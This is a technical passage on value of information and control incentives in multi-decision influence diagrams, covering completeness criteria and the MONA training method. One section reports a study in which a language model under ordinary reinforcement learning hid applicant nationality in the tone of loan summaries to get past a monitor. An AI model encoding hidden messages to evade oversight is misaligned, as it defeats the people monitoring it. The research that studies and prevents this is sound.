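If the criterion can remove an observation, the policy space isn't minimal. It is not known whether the converse holds, and Bareinboim and colleagues list a complete characterisation as an open problem.

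Their text relies on the 2020 theorem and doesn't strengthen it, but it offers a more visual way to check the closure condition. The analyst draws a dependency graph with an arrow into each variable in F from each member of V_Z, and an arrow into each target decision from each of its observations. The analyst marks the kept observations, which get no incoming arrows, then marks any variable whose parents are all marked. The removal is allowed if all of F ends up marked and each target decision observes all of its ancestors among the kept observations.

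Because the dependency graph has no cycles, the marking always reaches all of F, and only the ancestor requirement can fail. In the example with A and B, D₁'s only ancestor is A. D₂'s ancestors include one kept observation, C, which the agent sees at D₂, so the removal is allowed.

Read literally, this check is stricter than the closure condition. Suppose the agent sees C and a coin A at D₁, and sees D₁ and the coin at D₂. C, D₁ and D₂ all affect U, and the coin affects only the decisions. C is an ancestor of D₂ through D₁, but the agent doesn't see it at D₂, so the visual check does not allow removing the coin. The closure condition does, since fix({D₁}) contains A. The closure condition is right here, because the agent can make both decisions as if the coin had always landed the same way. The two methods agree in this case if the analyst stops tracing back at anything the agent will still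 observe at the decision.

### Larger diagrams and the search for a removal

In Lee and Bareinboim's largest example, the agent makes four decisions with these observations:

| Decision | Observations before | Observations after |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | C₁, C₂ | C₁ |
| D₂ | C₁, C₂, C₃ | C₁ |
| D₃ | C₄, C₅ | C₄ |
| D₄ | C₄, C₅, C₆ | C₄ |

C₂ depends on C₁, and C₃ depends on C₂ and D₁. An agent that sees only C₁ at D₂ can work out the pretend value of C₂, then what it did at D₁, and then the pretend value of C₃. The other half of the diagram works the same way. If hidden causes also link the four removed variables, the analyst puts those causes in H, and the proof fixes them at a single best combination that all four decisions share. If every variable is binary, the number of deterministic policies falls from 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, to 2⁸ = 256.

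Lee and Bareinboim add that the reduced policy space is minimal. In their supporting model, C₁ and C₄ each contain two random bits, and the agent is rewarded if the parity of its four actions matches the parity of the four bits. This model doesn't quite establish minimality, because the agent can report the parity of C₁'s two bits at D₁ and then doesn't need to observe C₁ at D₂. The argument works if the utility is instead 1 when each action matches its corresponding bit and 0 otherwise. Removing any of the remaining observations then lowers the best expected utility to at most 0.5.

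Checking a proposed removal is easy, but finding one is harder than with repeated deletion. The analyst has to choose the target decisions, the variables to fix, any hidden causes and an order. The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the diagram. Lee and Bareinboim suggest a brute-force search through the policy spaces.

The search can still help if the agent has to learn a good policy by trial and error. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated this on a small graph with 15 policy spaces, of which 7 are minimal under optimality. They measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy. Averaged over 100 simulations, regret was 1,135 for a learner that considered all 15 spaces and 195 for one that considered only the minimal spaces. Some of the discarded spaces differed in their decisions as well as their observations, so the lower regret does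 not come only from dropping observations.

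## How far the insoluble criterion is known to be exact

Lee and Bareinboim's criterion is sound, but nobody has proved that it is complete in general. In 2024, Carey and colleagues proved completeness for a class of graphs that includes many insoluble ones.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes a single utility node U. For an observation X, let S_X contain every decision other than X, together with everything those decisions observe apart from X itself. There are three conditions:

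- **A.** Every decision has a directed path to U.
- **B.** For every arrow X → D into a decision, Fa(D) \ {X} does not d-separate X from U.
- **C.** For every such arrow, ⌈S_X⌉ does not d-separate Π_D from U.

If all three hold, then for each arrow X → D into a decision there is a model in which X has positive value for D, though different arrows may need different models.

Conditions A and B mean that the two simple tests remove nothing. Condition C means that condition I of LB-factorizability fails when the analyst tries to remove X alone and makes every other decision a target.

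The original tag diagram, L → D₁ → D₂ → U with L → U, meets all three conditions. For L → D₁, the known set is {D₁, D₂}, and the path Π₁ → D₁ ← L → U is active. For D₁ → D₂, the known set is {D₂}, and the path Π₂ → D₂ ← D₁ ← L → U is active. By the theorem, both seeing the leak and remembering the tag can therefore have value, which agrees with the direct calculation in the pump example.

In the diagram D₁ → D₂ → U with D₁ → U, by contrast, D₁ has no observations and is always implied. It blocks the path from Π₂ to U, so condition C fails. This is the correct result, because observing D₁ at D₂ never has value.

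### Why the conditions cover the whole graph

An arrow can pass all three conditions and still have no value because a different arrow fails. Suppose the technician remembers the leak and the tags are free, so the tag diagram also has the arrow L → D₂. Then L → D₁ passes, since D₁ has a directed path to U and L → U keeps the relevant paths active. But seeing the leak in the morning has no value in any model, because a technician who remembers the leak can ignore the tag.

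The problem is the arrow D₁ → D₂, which fails condition B. L has value at D₁ only in models where the technician gains by using the tag at D₂, and such models exist only if D₁ → D₂ has its own info path. The same applies to every later decision on the control path. The theorem covers all of them by imposing its conditions on every arrow into a decision.

### Info paths for remembered decisions

The soluble theorem covers only observations that are chance variables, whereas this one also covers remembered decisions. If X is a decision, an info path that leaves X along an outgoing arrow may be useless. In the matching game, for example, the agent can fix both actions in advance and gain nothing from remembering the first. The info path should instead leave X through something uncertain that the agent saw when it chose X.

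Condition C guarantees that such a variable exists. If S_X contained everything the agent saw at X, X would be implied and would block every path from Π_D to U. So the agent must see some variable N at X that is not in ⌈S_X⌉. N must be a chance variable, since S_X contains all the other decisions, and no other decision can observe it. The info path starts X ← N, where N is the leak in the tag diagram.

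No other decision can lie on an info path. If it were the middle of a chain or fork, it would block the path because it is in the known set. If it were a collider, it would observe its neighbours on the path, and at least one of them would be in the known set and block the path.

The new proof also avoids the endless loop that made the soluble proof fail in the tag diagram. Carey and colleagues start the control path further back, at the chance variable L, so it becomes L → D₁ → D₂ → U. The info path D₁ ← L → U overlaps the control path between D₁ and L, and the proof keeps only the rest, L → U. The info path for L → D₁ is also L → U. A single random signal at L can therefore give the technician a reason both to set the tag correctly and to read it.

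Another difference is that in a soluble diagram, each collider on an info path has a directed path to the decision where its value is needed, whereas the proof here requires only a directed path from the collider to U. That path may pass through other decisions, so the agent may learn about a collider at one decision and have to pass the information on to another.

### Limiting what an earlier decision can say

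An agent that can pass on information can also pass on too much. The earlier example of a decision that gives the answer away has these arrows:

- X → W ← Q → U
- X → D₁ and W → D₁
- X → D₂, D₁ → D₂ and D₂ → U

The graph meets all three conditions, so observing X at D₂ must have value in some model. The observation has no value in the first model, the exclusive-or game, because the agent can work out Q at D₁ and send it to D₂.

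In the second model, Q now consists of two fair bits, one on the card in each of the two envelopes. X is the number of an envelope, and W is the bit on its card. D₁ still has only two actions. At D₂ the agent names an envelope and a bit, and earns 1 if that bit is on that envelope's card.

An agent that sees X at D₂ can send W through D₁ and then report envelope X with that bit, which always earns 1. Without X, it has to base its report on a single bit. One strategy is always to name envelope 0. If X = 0, the bit sent through D₁ gives the card in that envelope. If X = 1, the agent has not seen that card and has to guess. This earns 0.75 on average, and no other strategy does better without X.

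| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in Q | 1 | 2 |
| Actions at D₁ | 2 | 2 |
| Best expected utility with X at D₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Best expected utility without it | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value of X at D₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

With four actions at D₁, the agent could send both the envelope number and the bit, and X would again be worthless.

The agent earns 1 for any correct statement about a card, whether or not it names envelope X, so a guess can succeed. Suppose X = 0 and the cards show 0 and 1. The agent has seen a 0, and if it guesses that envelope 1 holds a 1, it is right. But it would have seen the same things if both cards had shown 0, and then the same report would have been wrong. Since both cases have positive probability, an agent that guesses can't earn 1 every time.

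For info paths with more colliders, Carey and colleagues repeat this step with longer strings of random bits. The value of each string gives a position in the next, and each collider shows the bit at that position. If the first string has 5 bits, the second needs 32 and the third 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The agent must report the first string and the bit at each collider. If any part of its report could be wrong, the strings could take values that look the same to the agent but make the report fail.

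### Counting bits

The last step is to show that the agent's other observations can't replace X. For example, suppose a plant has four valves, each independently stuck with probability 0.5. In the morning, the technician sees the state of all four (N) and learns which one the plant will need that night (X). The technician then leaves a note with three yes-or-no marks (D₁). In the evening, the technician sees the note and X but has forgotten everything else, and says whether valve X is stuck (D₂), earning 1 for a correct answer.

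If the technician sees X in the morning, one mark is enough for a perfect score. Otherwise, the technician can record three of the valves and must guess when the plant needs the fourth, which earns 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.875. No other way of using the three marks does better, because they allow only eight different notes for sixteen possible states, so at least eight states must lead to a wrong answer about at least one valve. Seeing X in the morning is therefore worth 0.125, but it would be worth nothing if the note had room for four marks.

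In the general model, the signal at the start of the control path has k random bits, and k is chosen large enough that no other route can carry what X provides. Let b be the largest number of observations at any decision, and c the largest number of the proof's paths that pass through any one variable. Apart from X, the observations at D carry at most bc bits between them. (When D sees a long string like N, as in the second case below, that string is extra.) There are two cases:

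1. If the next variable after D on the control path is a chance variable, D has to take at least 2ᵏ different values to pass on the signal. Without X, its other observations have at most 2^(bc) combinations of values, so the agent fails if k > bc.
2. If the next variable is a decision, D has to pick out one bit from a string of 2ᵏ bits, and X gives its position. This is the same problem as with the valves. D's action has at most k + c bits. The other observations may give hints about the position, but for each of their 2^(bc) combinations the action can convey at most k + c bits of the string. The agent fails if 2ᵏ > (k + c) · 2^(bc).

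The second inequality implies the first, and some k always satisfies it because 2ᵏ eventually outgrows any multiple of k + c. Carey and colleagues state a weaker requirement, 2ᵏ > (k + c)bc, which does not guarantee either count. With b = c = 3, it allows k = 7, although the first case requires k > 9. The corrected inequality gives k = 14. The theorem still holds because its proof only requires a large enough k.

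### Graphs that the theorem does not cover directly

Condition C is sufficient for value but not necessary. Suppose the tag diagram has a third decision, D₃, at which the agent also sees the leak, with the arrows L → D₃ → U. The known set for D₁ → D₂ now contains L, so D₁ is implied and condition C fails. But the tag is still worth 0.5 in any model where U does not depend on D₃ and is otherwise unchanged.

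Some soluble diagrams fail condition C too. Take the pump that the technician looks after for two days, but suppose that only Tuesday's payoff counts. The arrows are:

- H₁ → D₁, H₁ → H₂ and D₁ → H₂
- H₂ → D₂, H₂ → U and D₂ → U

The known set for H₁ → D₁ is {D₁, D₂, H₂}, which contains both of U's parents and therefore blocks every path to U. But this diagram is soluble, and repeated deletion keeps H₁ → D₁, so by van Merwijk and colleagues' theorem, seeing the pump's condition on Monday can have value. Neither theorem covers all the cases that the other covers.

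An analyst can often avoid this problem by pruning the graph with the edits from the soluble proof, since any value found in the smaller graph also exists in the original. Deleting D₃ restores the tag diagram. Deleting D₂ from the pump example leaves a single-decision graph that meets all three conditions.

The harder graphs are those where pruning doesn't help and the criterion still removes nothing. To deal with them, one would have to show that the criterion's other requirements (conditions II and III and the closure condition) are also necessary.

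If there are no hidden causes to fix, conditions II and III are each easy to meet alone, but they can conflict. Any order that follows the arrows satisfies condition III, and an order that puts the kept observations first satisfies condition II. But if both pump decisions are targets and the analyst tries to remove H₁, condition III requires the order H₁, D₁, H₂, which violates condition II because H₂ depends on H₁.

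Carey and colleagues prove that when LB-factorizability fails, the graph contains useful paths. If conditions A and B hold but X alone cannot be factored out, there is an info path from X and a control path from one of the target decisions, and the two meet either at U or at another observation. In the pump example, the paths from H₁ and D₁ meet at H₂. Applying the same step to H₂ gives paths from H₂ and D₂ that meet at U. Such paths must still be turned into a model where X has value, and nobody has found a way to do this for every graph.

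### Adding noise to a rival channel

In the next example, D₁ is an earlier decision and D is the one where X is under test. The arrows are:

- X → D₁ and Q → D₁
- X → C and D₁ → C
- X → D, C → D and D₁ → D
- D → U, C → U and Q → U

Condition C fails for X → D because the agent sees Q at D₁ and C at D, so the known set contains all of U's parents. Pruning doesn't help, because this problem remains as long as D₁ is in the graph, and if D₁ is deleted, X can reach U only through D and C, both of which the agent knows.

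The paths suggest a model in which D₁ should both pass on the card from envelope X and copy X, so that the copy can be compared with the original at C. But the agent sees D₁ at D, so it can read X from the copy and does not need to observe X directly.

Carey and colleagues repair the model by hiding X. They allow only two actions at D₁, just enough to convey one card. They also change C so that it no longer depends on D₁ and copies X with 99% accuracy. At D, the agent names an envelope and a card. It earns 10 if the card is right and another 1 if the envelope number equals C.

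| Policy | Card reward | Envelope reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| See X at D and name envelope X | 10 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
| Not see X at D and name envelope C | 9.95 | 1 | 10.95 |
| Not see X at D and always name envelope 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

In the first two rows, D₁ passes on the card from envelope X. An agent that names envelope C therefore has the right card 99% of the time and has a 50% chance of having it otherwise, which gives 0.99 · 10 + 0.01 · 5 = 9.95. In the last row, D₁ always passes on the card from envelope 0. No policy without X does better than 10.95, so observing X is worth 0.04.

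The noise is essential, because if C were an exact copy, the agent could read X from it and earn 11, so observing X would be worth nothing. More noise makes X more valuable, up to a point. With 90% accuracy, the best totals are 10.9 with X and 10.5 without it, so X is worth 0.4. If C were a coin toss, X would be worth nothing, since the agent could always name envelope 0 and earn 10.5 with or without X.

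### Hiding a message in two actions

This repair fails when Carey and colleagues add two decisions, D₂ and D₃, between C and the utility. They keep the rest of the model the same, but the agent is supposed to copy C at D₂ and then copy D₂ at D₃, and the reward of 1 depends on the relayed value instead of on C.

The agent can do better by ignoring C. It still passes on the right card at D₁, but at D₃ it chooses D₂ ⊕ X. At D it sees both actions and calculates

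D₂ ⊕ D₃ = D₂ ⊕ (D₂ ⊕ X) = X

It can therefore name envelope X with the right card and earn 10 without observing X at D. To earn the other 1 as well, it always chooses 0 at D₂, so that D₃ equals X and matches the envelope number. The total is 11, the most that any policy can earn, and X has no value at D in this model. (Carey's thesis prints a reward that checks D₂, while the policy puts X in D₃. The total is 11 once the reward checks D₃.)

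The noise in C makes no difference because the agent is no longer using C to learn X. Limiting the number of actions doesn't help, because D₂ and D₃ each need at least two actions to relay C, and two are enough for the hidden message. Making each action uninformative on its own wouldn't be enough either. If D₂ were a fair coin toss, neither D₂ nor D₃ alone would carry any information about X, but together they would still determine it.

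### Why this does not settle completeness

Proving completeness requires constructing a model for every observation that the criterion leaves in place. Carey and colleagues had only one general method for building such models, and it fails with the extra decisions, so their proof does not cover those cases.

Proving the criterion incomplete would require finding an observation that it cannot remove but that has zero value in every model with the same graph. One model in which the observation is worthless is not enough, because two of the graphs above had such a model and also a second one in which X had value. The graph with the hidden message may also have a model, not yet found, in which the observation has value. If it doesn't, proving this would require an argument that covers all models, like the one showing that the film star can always ignore the poster. Carey and colleagues say that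 hard cases like this could be a starting point for a proof that the criterion is incomplete.

Carey and colleagues left the question open in their *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* paper, and no later work appears to have settled it. The related problem of minimality under optimality was also still open in June 2026. Bareinboim and colleagues report a complete answer to that problem only for agents that choose which variables to set without observing anything.

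The 2024 theorem doesn't solve that problem even for the graphs it covers, because it provides separate models and minimality requires a single one. Running the separate models side by side and adding their rewards might not work, because the agent could use spare actions in one model to send itself messages about another.

The gap matters most to a designer when the criterion removes nothing. Carey and colleagues give the example of an AI system that receives corrections from a human overseer. If a correction can reach the system's decisions only through observations that have no value, some optimal policy ignores it. When the criterion rules out all those observations, the designer knows that such a policy exists in every model. When it doesn't, and the theorem doesn't apply even after pruning, the designer cannot yet determine from the graph alone whether the system could ever have a reason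 to respond. Carey describes the progress towards a complete criterion as "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety.

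## When influencing a variable pays across several decisions

An agent that forgets may do better by leaving itself messages, which requires changing something in its environment. In the original tag diagram, the technician saw the morning's action directly in the evening. Suppose a label printer now stands between the two decisions. In the morning, the technician sees which of two pumps is leaking (Z, a fair bit) and types "left" or "right" into the printer (D₁), which produces a note (M). In the evening, the technician reads the note and shuts down a pump (D₂), earning 1 for the leaking pump and 0 for the other. The arrows are Z → D₁ → M → D₂ → U and Z → U. If the technician remembers which pump is leaking, there is also an arrow Z → D₂.

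### What the note is worth

Suppose the printer always prints what the technician types. A technician who forgets the leak can type the truth, follow the note and earn 1. If typing had no effect on the note, the note would carry no information about the leak, and the technician would have to guess, earning 0.5 on average. Being able to influence the note is therefore worth 0.5. A technician who remembers the leak earns 1 either way, so the influence is worth nothing. The printer and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so the technician has a reason to influence the note only because of the forgetting.

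The note also meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the technician forgets, the evening rule is to follow the note, and the right pump is leaking. The technician types "right" and earns 1. If the note instead said what it would have said after typing "left", the technician would shut down the wrong pump and earn 0. The only other optimal policy is to type the side that isn't leaking and then shut down the pump the note doesn't name. Under that policy, the same change to the note also lowers the payoff from 1 to 0.

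The value of control over the note is zero in this model, because the printer already behaves in the best possible way. With a less reliable printer it can be positive. Suppose the note matches what the technician typed 80% of the time:

| Best expected utility | Leak forgotten | Leak remembered |
|---|---|---|
| With the printer as it is | 0.8 | 1 |
| If typing had no effect on the note | 0.5 | 1 |
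| If the technician could also set how the printer behaves | 1 | 1 |

A forgetful technician's existing influence is worth 0.3, and the value of control is another 0.2. Both are zero for a technician who remembers.

Response incentives follow the same pattern. If the technician forgets, every optimal policy makes the typing depend on the leak, but a technician who remembers can type "left" every morning and still follow an optimal policy.

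These results come from direct calculation, because neither completeness theorem for value of information covers the diagram with forgetting. The diagram is insoluble, for the same reason as the tag diagram, and it fails condition C of the theorem that Carey and colleagues proved in 2024. For the arrow M → D₂, the known set is {Z, D₁, D₂}, which contains both of U's parents and so blocks every path from the rule at D₂ to U. The 2024 theorem still helps indirectly, because it covers the tag diagram, and an exact printer turns any model of that diagram into a model of this one with the same payoffs.

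### Paths through later decisions

In an influence diagram with several decisions, a path from one decision to the utility may pass through a later decision, where the agent chooses whether to act on what it observes.

Carey and colleagues state a condition for such paths, without proof, in the introduction to their paper. An agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to get an outcome only if a directed path runs from one of the agent's decisions, through the variable, to the outcome. Wherever the path enters another decision, the observation just before that decision must be material for it. The path D₁ → M → D₂ → U therefore meets the condition if the technician forgets the leak, but not if the technician remembers it, because the note is then immaterial.

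The condition is too strict if "material" refers to a single model. Suppose the technician photocopies the note and finds two identical copies in the evening, but has forgotten the leak. Neither copy is material, because the technician could lose either one and still read the other. But the technician still has to type the right thing in the morning, and would earn only 0.5 if typing had no effect. The condition gives the right answer here if it requires only that the observation could be material in some model with the same graph. Each copy meets that requirement, since it would be worth 0.5 if the other were always blank.

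An agent that remembers its earlier observations can still have reason to influence a later one. In the envelope game from the soluble proof, the agent sees X at both decisions, but its choice at D₁ determines which card it sees. If envelope 0 were always the one opened, the best expected utility would fall from 2 to 1.75. Opening an envelope gives the agent new information, whereas the technician's note can only repeat what the technician knew in the morning.

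### What the minimal reduction rules out

The argument that made repeated deletion sound for value of information also gives sound tests for control and response. In every model, soluble or not:

- X has no value of control if the minimal reduction contains no directed path from X to a utility.
- Some optimal policy does not respond to X at D if the minimal reduction contains no directed path from X to D.
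- Under some optimal policy, D has no effect on utility by way of X if the minimal reduction contains no directed path from D through X to a utility.

The last two follow almost immediately. Deleting nonrequisite observations never lowers the best expected utility, so some optimal policy uses only the observations that remain. Under that policy, one variable can affect another only along arrows in the minimal reduction, so there is no effect if the relevant path is missing. A response incentive or an instrumental control incentive requires the effect under every optimal policy, so a single optimal policy without the effect rules out the incentive.

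Value of control takes one more step. Let g be any new rule for X. The model in which X follows g has the same graph, so it also has an optimal policy π̃ that uses only the remaining observations. If no directed path leads from X to a utility in the reduction, X has no effect on the utilities under π̃. The policy therefore earns the same when X goes back to its original behaviour:

max over π with g = E_π̃[U with g] = E_π̃[U] ≤ max over π without g

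The agent therefore gains nothing by setting X's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues use this argument for one decision, and it extends to several because repeated deletion is sound for any number of decisions.

The single-decision test for an instrumental control incentive did not need the reduction. A directed path that starts at D cannot return to D, so deleting arrows into D does not affect it. With several decisions, the path can enter a different decision along an arrow that the reduction deletes.

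In the note example with memory, the known set for M → D₂ is {Z, D₂}, which blocks every path from M to U, so the procedure deletes the arrow. D₁ then cannot affect any utility, so the procedure also deletes Z → D₁. This leaves Z → D₂ → U, Z → U and a separate D₁ → M. The tests show that in every model with this graph, control over the note has no value, and some optimal policy ignores the leak when typing and never acts on the note. Without the memory, the procedure deletes nothing, and the calculations above show that the note can matter in all three ways.

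In insoluble diagrams, these tests can fail to rule out incentives that no model of the diagram has. Suppose an agent sets a dial (D₁) without seeing anything. Later, having forgotten the setting, it reads a gauge (X) that shows it and then pulls a lever (D₂). The payoff (U) depends on the dial and the lever, so the arrows are D₁ → X → D₂ → U and D₁ → U. Repeated deletion keeps X → D₂ because the path X ← D₁ → U is active. But the agent can choose the best pair of actions in advance, so it never needs to read the gauge or influence it.

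Lee and Bareinboim's criterion does remove the gauge, because D₁ has no observations and so a deterministic policy fixes D₁'s value. An analyst can also apply the three path tests to the graph left after such a removal, because the arguments above require only that the agent can give up the deleted observations without loss in every model.

Whether a surviving path always makes the incentive possible is a separate question. In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues left the several-decision versions of value of control, instrumental control incentives and response incentives to future work, and suggested extending the tools from their proof to them.

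### Four kinds of incentive

The tests above cover all optimal policies at once, but an analyst may also want to study a particular optimal policy or one that is not optimal. In 2024, Carey proposed definitions for these cases. They fix a policy's rules at every decision except D, then check whether the remaining single-decision problem has the incentive. The result can depend on the policy, so there are four versions. The table applies them to the instrumental control incentive on the note in the morning, with an exact printer.

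| Name | Policies under which the incentive must be present | Leak forgotten | Leak remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | all policies | no | no |
| A-optimal | all optimal policies | yes | no |
| E-optimal | at least one optimal policy | yes | yes |
| E-pre-optimal | at least one policy | yes | yes |

An incentive of one kind implies every kind below it in the table. The top row is "no" because the technician might ignore the note in the evening, and typing the truth would then achieve nothing. The E-optimal incentive remains even with memory. Typing the truth and following the note earns 1, so it is an optimal policy even for a technician who could rely on memory, and a wrong note would lower the payoff if the technician follows it. The minimal reduction therefore shows that the agent can do without the note, but not that every optimal agent will refrain from influencing it.

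Carey illustrates the definitions with a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. The agent sets one digit at each of two decisions and earns 1 if the lock opens. Every optimal policy sets the first digit to 9, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so the agent has no such incentive. The incentive is therefore A-optimal but not A-pre-optimal. If the agent instead earned 1 for each correct digit, it would have the incentive on the second digit under every policy.

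Carey proves that the single-decision tests can rule out all four kinds if the analyst treats every other decision as a chance node. Any decision rule is a distribution that a chance node could have, so if no distribution can produce the incentive, no rule can either. The converse holds for the E-pre-optimal kind, because if some distribution produces the incentive, the agent could follow that distribution as its rule.

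For instrumental control incentives, the copying model from the single-decision proof gives exact tests for three of the kinds:

- **E-optimal and E-pre-optimal.** Either is possible exactly when the original graph has a directed path from D through X to a utility. Let the agent copy at the other decisions on the path too. That policy is optimal, and D affects the utility through X just as it does with one decision.
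- **A-pre-optimal.** This is possible exactly when one of these paths contains no decision other than D. If every path contains another decision, a policy that makes all the other decisions constant removes the effect. If one path contains none, the copying model works whatever the agent does elsewhere.

The A-optimal kind matches the usual definition of an instrumental control incentive, but it is harder to tell whether a graph allows it. The incentive is possible if some path contains no other decision, and impossible if the minimal reduction contains no path. The difficult cases are graphs where every path left in the minimal reduction passes through another decision. The note example with forgetting and the dial and gauge example both have this form, but the first has the incentive and the second never does. For several decisions, Carey claims only that the tests are sound.

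### Treating later decisions as fixed

A simpler approach is to analyse each action on its own and treat everything after it, including the agent's later actions, as part of the environment. *MONA* takes this approach in its incentive theorem, which compares ordinary reinforcement learning with training each action only on its immediate reward and approval. In the notation used here, Dᵢ is the current action, Sᵢ is the state it leads to, and Uⱼ is the reward at step j.

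For ordinary reinforcement learning, the proof uses the path

Dᵢ → Sᵢ → Sᵢ₊₁ → … → Sⱼ → Uⱼ

for the current step and every later one. The theorem says that the agent has an incentive on all these states and rewards, but the test it relies on shows only that some environment with this graph creates them. No later action lies on the path, so the incentive is possible whatever the agent does afterwards, and treating later actions as fixed does not affect this result.

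Under the other training method, the current action's objective excludes later rewards, and no arrows lead from later states or rewards to anything the objective includes. This half of the theorem also holds regardless of the agent's later behaviour.

How the analyst treats later decisions does matter if every path runs through one of them. The next table shows whether the technician has an instrumental control incentive on the note in the morning under each treatment of the evening decision.

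| Evening rule | Leak forgotten | Leak remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: follow the note | yes | yes |
| Fixed: always shut down the left pump | no | no |
| Fixed: go by memory | not available | no |
| Chosen together with the morning rule | yes | no |

The last row shows whether the incentive is present under every optimal policy. Keeping the evening rule fixed can hide the incentive. If a forgetful technician always shuts down the left pump, typing the truth gains nothing, and if the technician always types "left", reading the note gains nothing. When both rules are in place, changing only one leaves the technician at 0.5, but changing both together earns 1.

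Fixing the rule can also create an incentive that the agent wouldn't have if it could also change the rule. A technician who remembers the leak but always follows the note in the evening has to make sure that the note is right. If the evening rule could change too, the technician could rely on memory instead.

The graphical version of the test treats the later decision as a chance node without specifying its distribution. This covers every possible evening rule, including the best one, so the test never misses an incentive and can make only this second kind of mistake. In the note example, it finds the path D₁ → M → D₂ → U both with and without the memory.

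Everitt and colleagues mention an intermediate approach, which they attribute to Shachter, that turns several decisions into one by filling in policies for the later ones. In a soluble diagram, the analyst can fill in a rule that is best whatever the agent did earlier. With memory, the evening rule is to shut down the pump that the technician remembers, which leaves no incentive on the note. This also removes the E-optimal incentive, because following the note is a best rule only if the morning's note is correct. Without memory, no such rule exists, because the best way to read the note depends on how the technician writes it.

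### Which treatment suits which agent

Treating later decisions as fixed makes sense if another system makes them, or if training will not change them. It also makes sense for an agent partway through training, because its later decision rules may be far from optimal. If the single-decision test finds no path, the analyst can rule out all four kinds of incentive without calculating a minimal reduction.

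By contrast, training an agent on the total reward from all its actions can jointly change how it writes and reads a message. Joint optimisation can also show that an agent doesn't need to influence a variable in cases where the simpler test may be unable to show this. But a designer who relies on this result has to consider which optimal policy the training will find, because the agent may learn to depend on an unnecessary message and then protect it.

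One of the experiments in *MONA* has the same structure as the note example, and both treatments help explain its results. A language model reviews made-up loan applications in two steps. It first summarises the application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention. It then accepts or rejects the application after seeing only the summary. In this data, the correct answer always agrees with nationality, but agrees with cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. The best expected score without nationality is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 1 if the summary can convey it.

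Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored above 0.4 without triggering the monitor, but its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality and left the correct answer the same. When they trained each step only on its own reward, the model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

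The designers withheld the application from the second step to keep nationality out of the decision. The missing memory arrow in the diagram represents this restriction, and it makes a hidden message in the summary worth sending. Restoring the arrow would make the message unnecessary, but only because the model could then use nationality directly.

To find out how much the two steps were coordinating, the researchers gave the summaries to a frozen copy of the original model and let it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the model in training. The summaries worked because of how the original model already responded to tone, as an analysis with a fixed later decision would predict. Later the gap grew, and *MONA* attributes this to the trained model becoming better at decoding its own summaries, while the frozen model became somewhat worse at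 using them. That improvement requires both steps to change. The gap alone does not prove that the model used a private code, because the model whose steps were trained separately showed a similar gap, even though it wrote neutral summaries and only learned to make better decisions from them.

Freezing the second decision does not remove the reason to influence it. In another test, the researchers trained the first step on approval alone, but calculated that approval by having a frozen model decide on the loan and scoring the result. The first step again learned to convey nationality through tone. In the diagram, this approval adds a path from the summary, through the frozen model's decision, to the first step's objective. The theorem assumes no such path exists, so *MONA* recommends basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on its results.

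### When the same behaviour has different incentives

Even if the approval is not calculated from actual results, an agent without an incentive to influence later states may behave the same as an agent with one. *MONA* proves that if the approval for each action equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, optimising each action separately produces an optimal policy for the whole task. The agent then performs as well as the best agent from ordinary reinforcement learning and may affect later states in the same way, although according to the incentive theorem, only the ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have an instrumental control incentive on those states.

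Carey makes a similar point about Q-learning, a method that learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action and then chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the action D affects a future state S, which affects the reward R. If the analyst takes R as the utility, the path D → S → R allows an instrumental control incentive on S. But the analyst could model only the part of the system that picks the action, with the predicted reward as its utility. The prediction depends on the current state and the action, not on the actual value of S, so no path runs through S to the utility and any effect on S counts as a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, and its effect on S may be just as closely tuned to getting reward when the second diagram classes it as a side effect.

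Carey defines an impact incentive to cover side effects. A variable has one if every optimal policy makes it differ, in at least some circumstances, by more than a chosen amount from its value under some baseline policy. With one decision, this is possible exactly when both the variable and a utility are descendants of the decision. S meets this condition in both diagrams of the Q-learner, so the disagreement between them does not arise for impact incentives.

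The disagreement over instrumental control incentives is unresolved. Carey suggests that more basic assumptions about causal mechanisms might determine which parts of a system count as decisions. But the classification would still depend on which variables the analyst treats as mechanisms and which as physical quantities. Carey leaves that dependence to further research.

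## How much an observation or a memory can be worth

The graph criteria show whether an observation can have value, but not how much. In the earlier example with three pumps and two tag colours, remembering the leak raised the best expected utility from 2/3 to 1. With n equally likely pumps and still only two colours, remembering the leak raises it from 2/n to 1, a factor of n/2. The graph is the same for every n, so the graph alone puts no upper bound on the value of remembering. A bound requires more detail, such as the number of possible chance outcomes.

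### Decision trees and information sets

A decision tree lists every possible course of events. Each branching point is a chance event or a decision, and each path ends at a leaf with a payoff. With two pumps and two colours, the tag example has eight leaves, one for each combination of leak, tag and shutdown.

An information set is a group of decision points that the agent can't tell apart, so it must use the same rule at all of them. In the evening, a technician who sees only the tag has two information sets, one for each colour. Each contains two decision points, because either pump may be leaking. Giving the agent more information splits these sets and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

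Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, use such trees to define the value of recall as a ratio:

value of recall = (best expected utility with perfect recall) / (best expected utility without it)

The value of recall is the agent's best expected utility with perfect recall divided by its best expected utility without it. All payoffs must be at least zero. To calculate the numerator, we split the information sets just enough to give the agent perfect recall, so that it regains what it once knew but learns nothing new. In one example, the best expected utility is 2/3 for the forgetful agent, 3/2 with perfect recall, and 2 if the agent also sees a chance event that it otherwise never observes. The value of recall is therefore (3/2)/(2/3) = 9/4. Using 2 as the numerator would give 3, but that would include the value of seeing the chance event.

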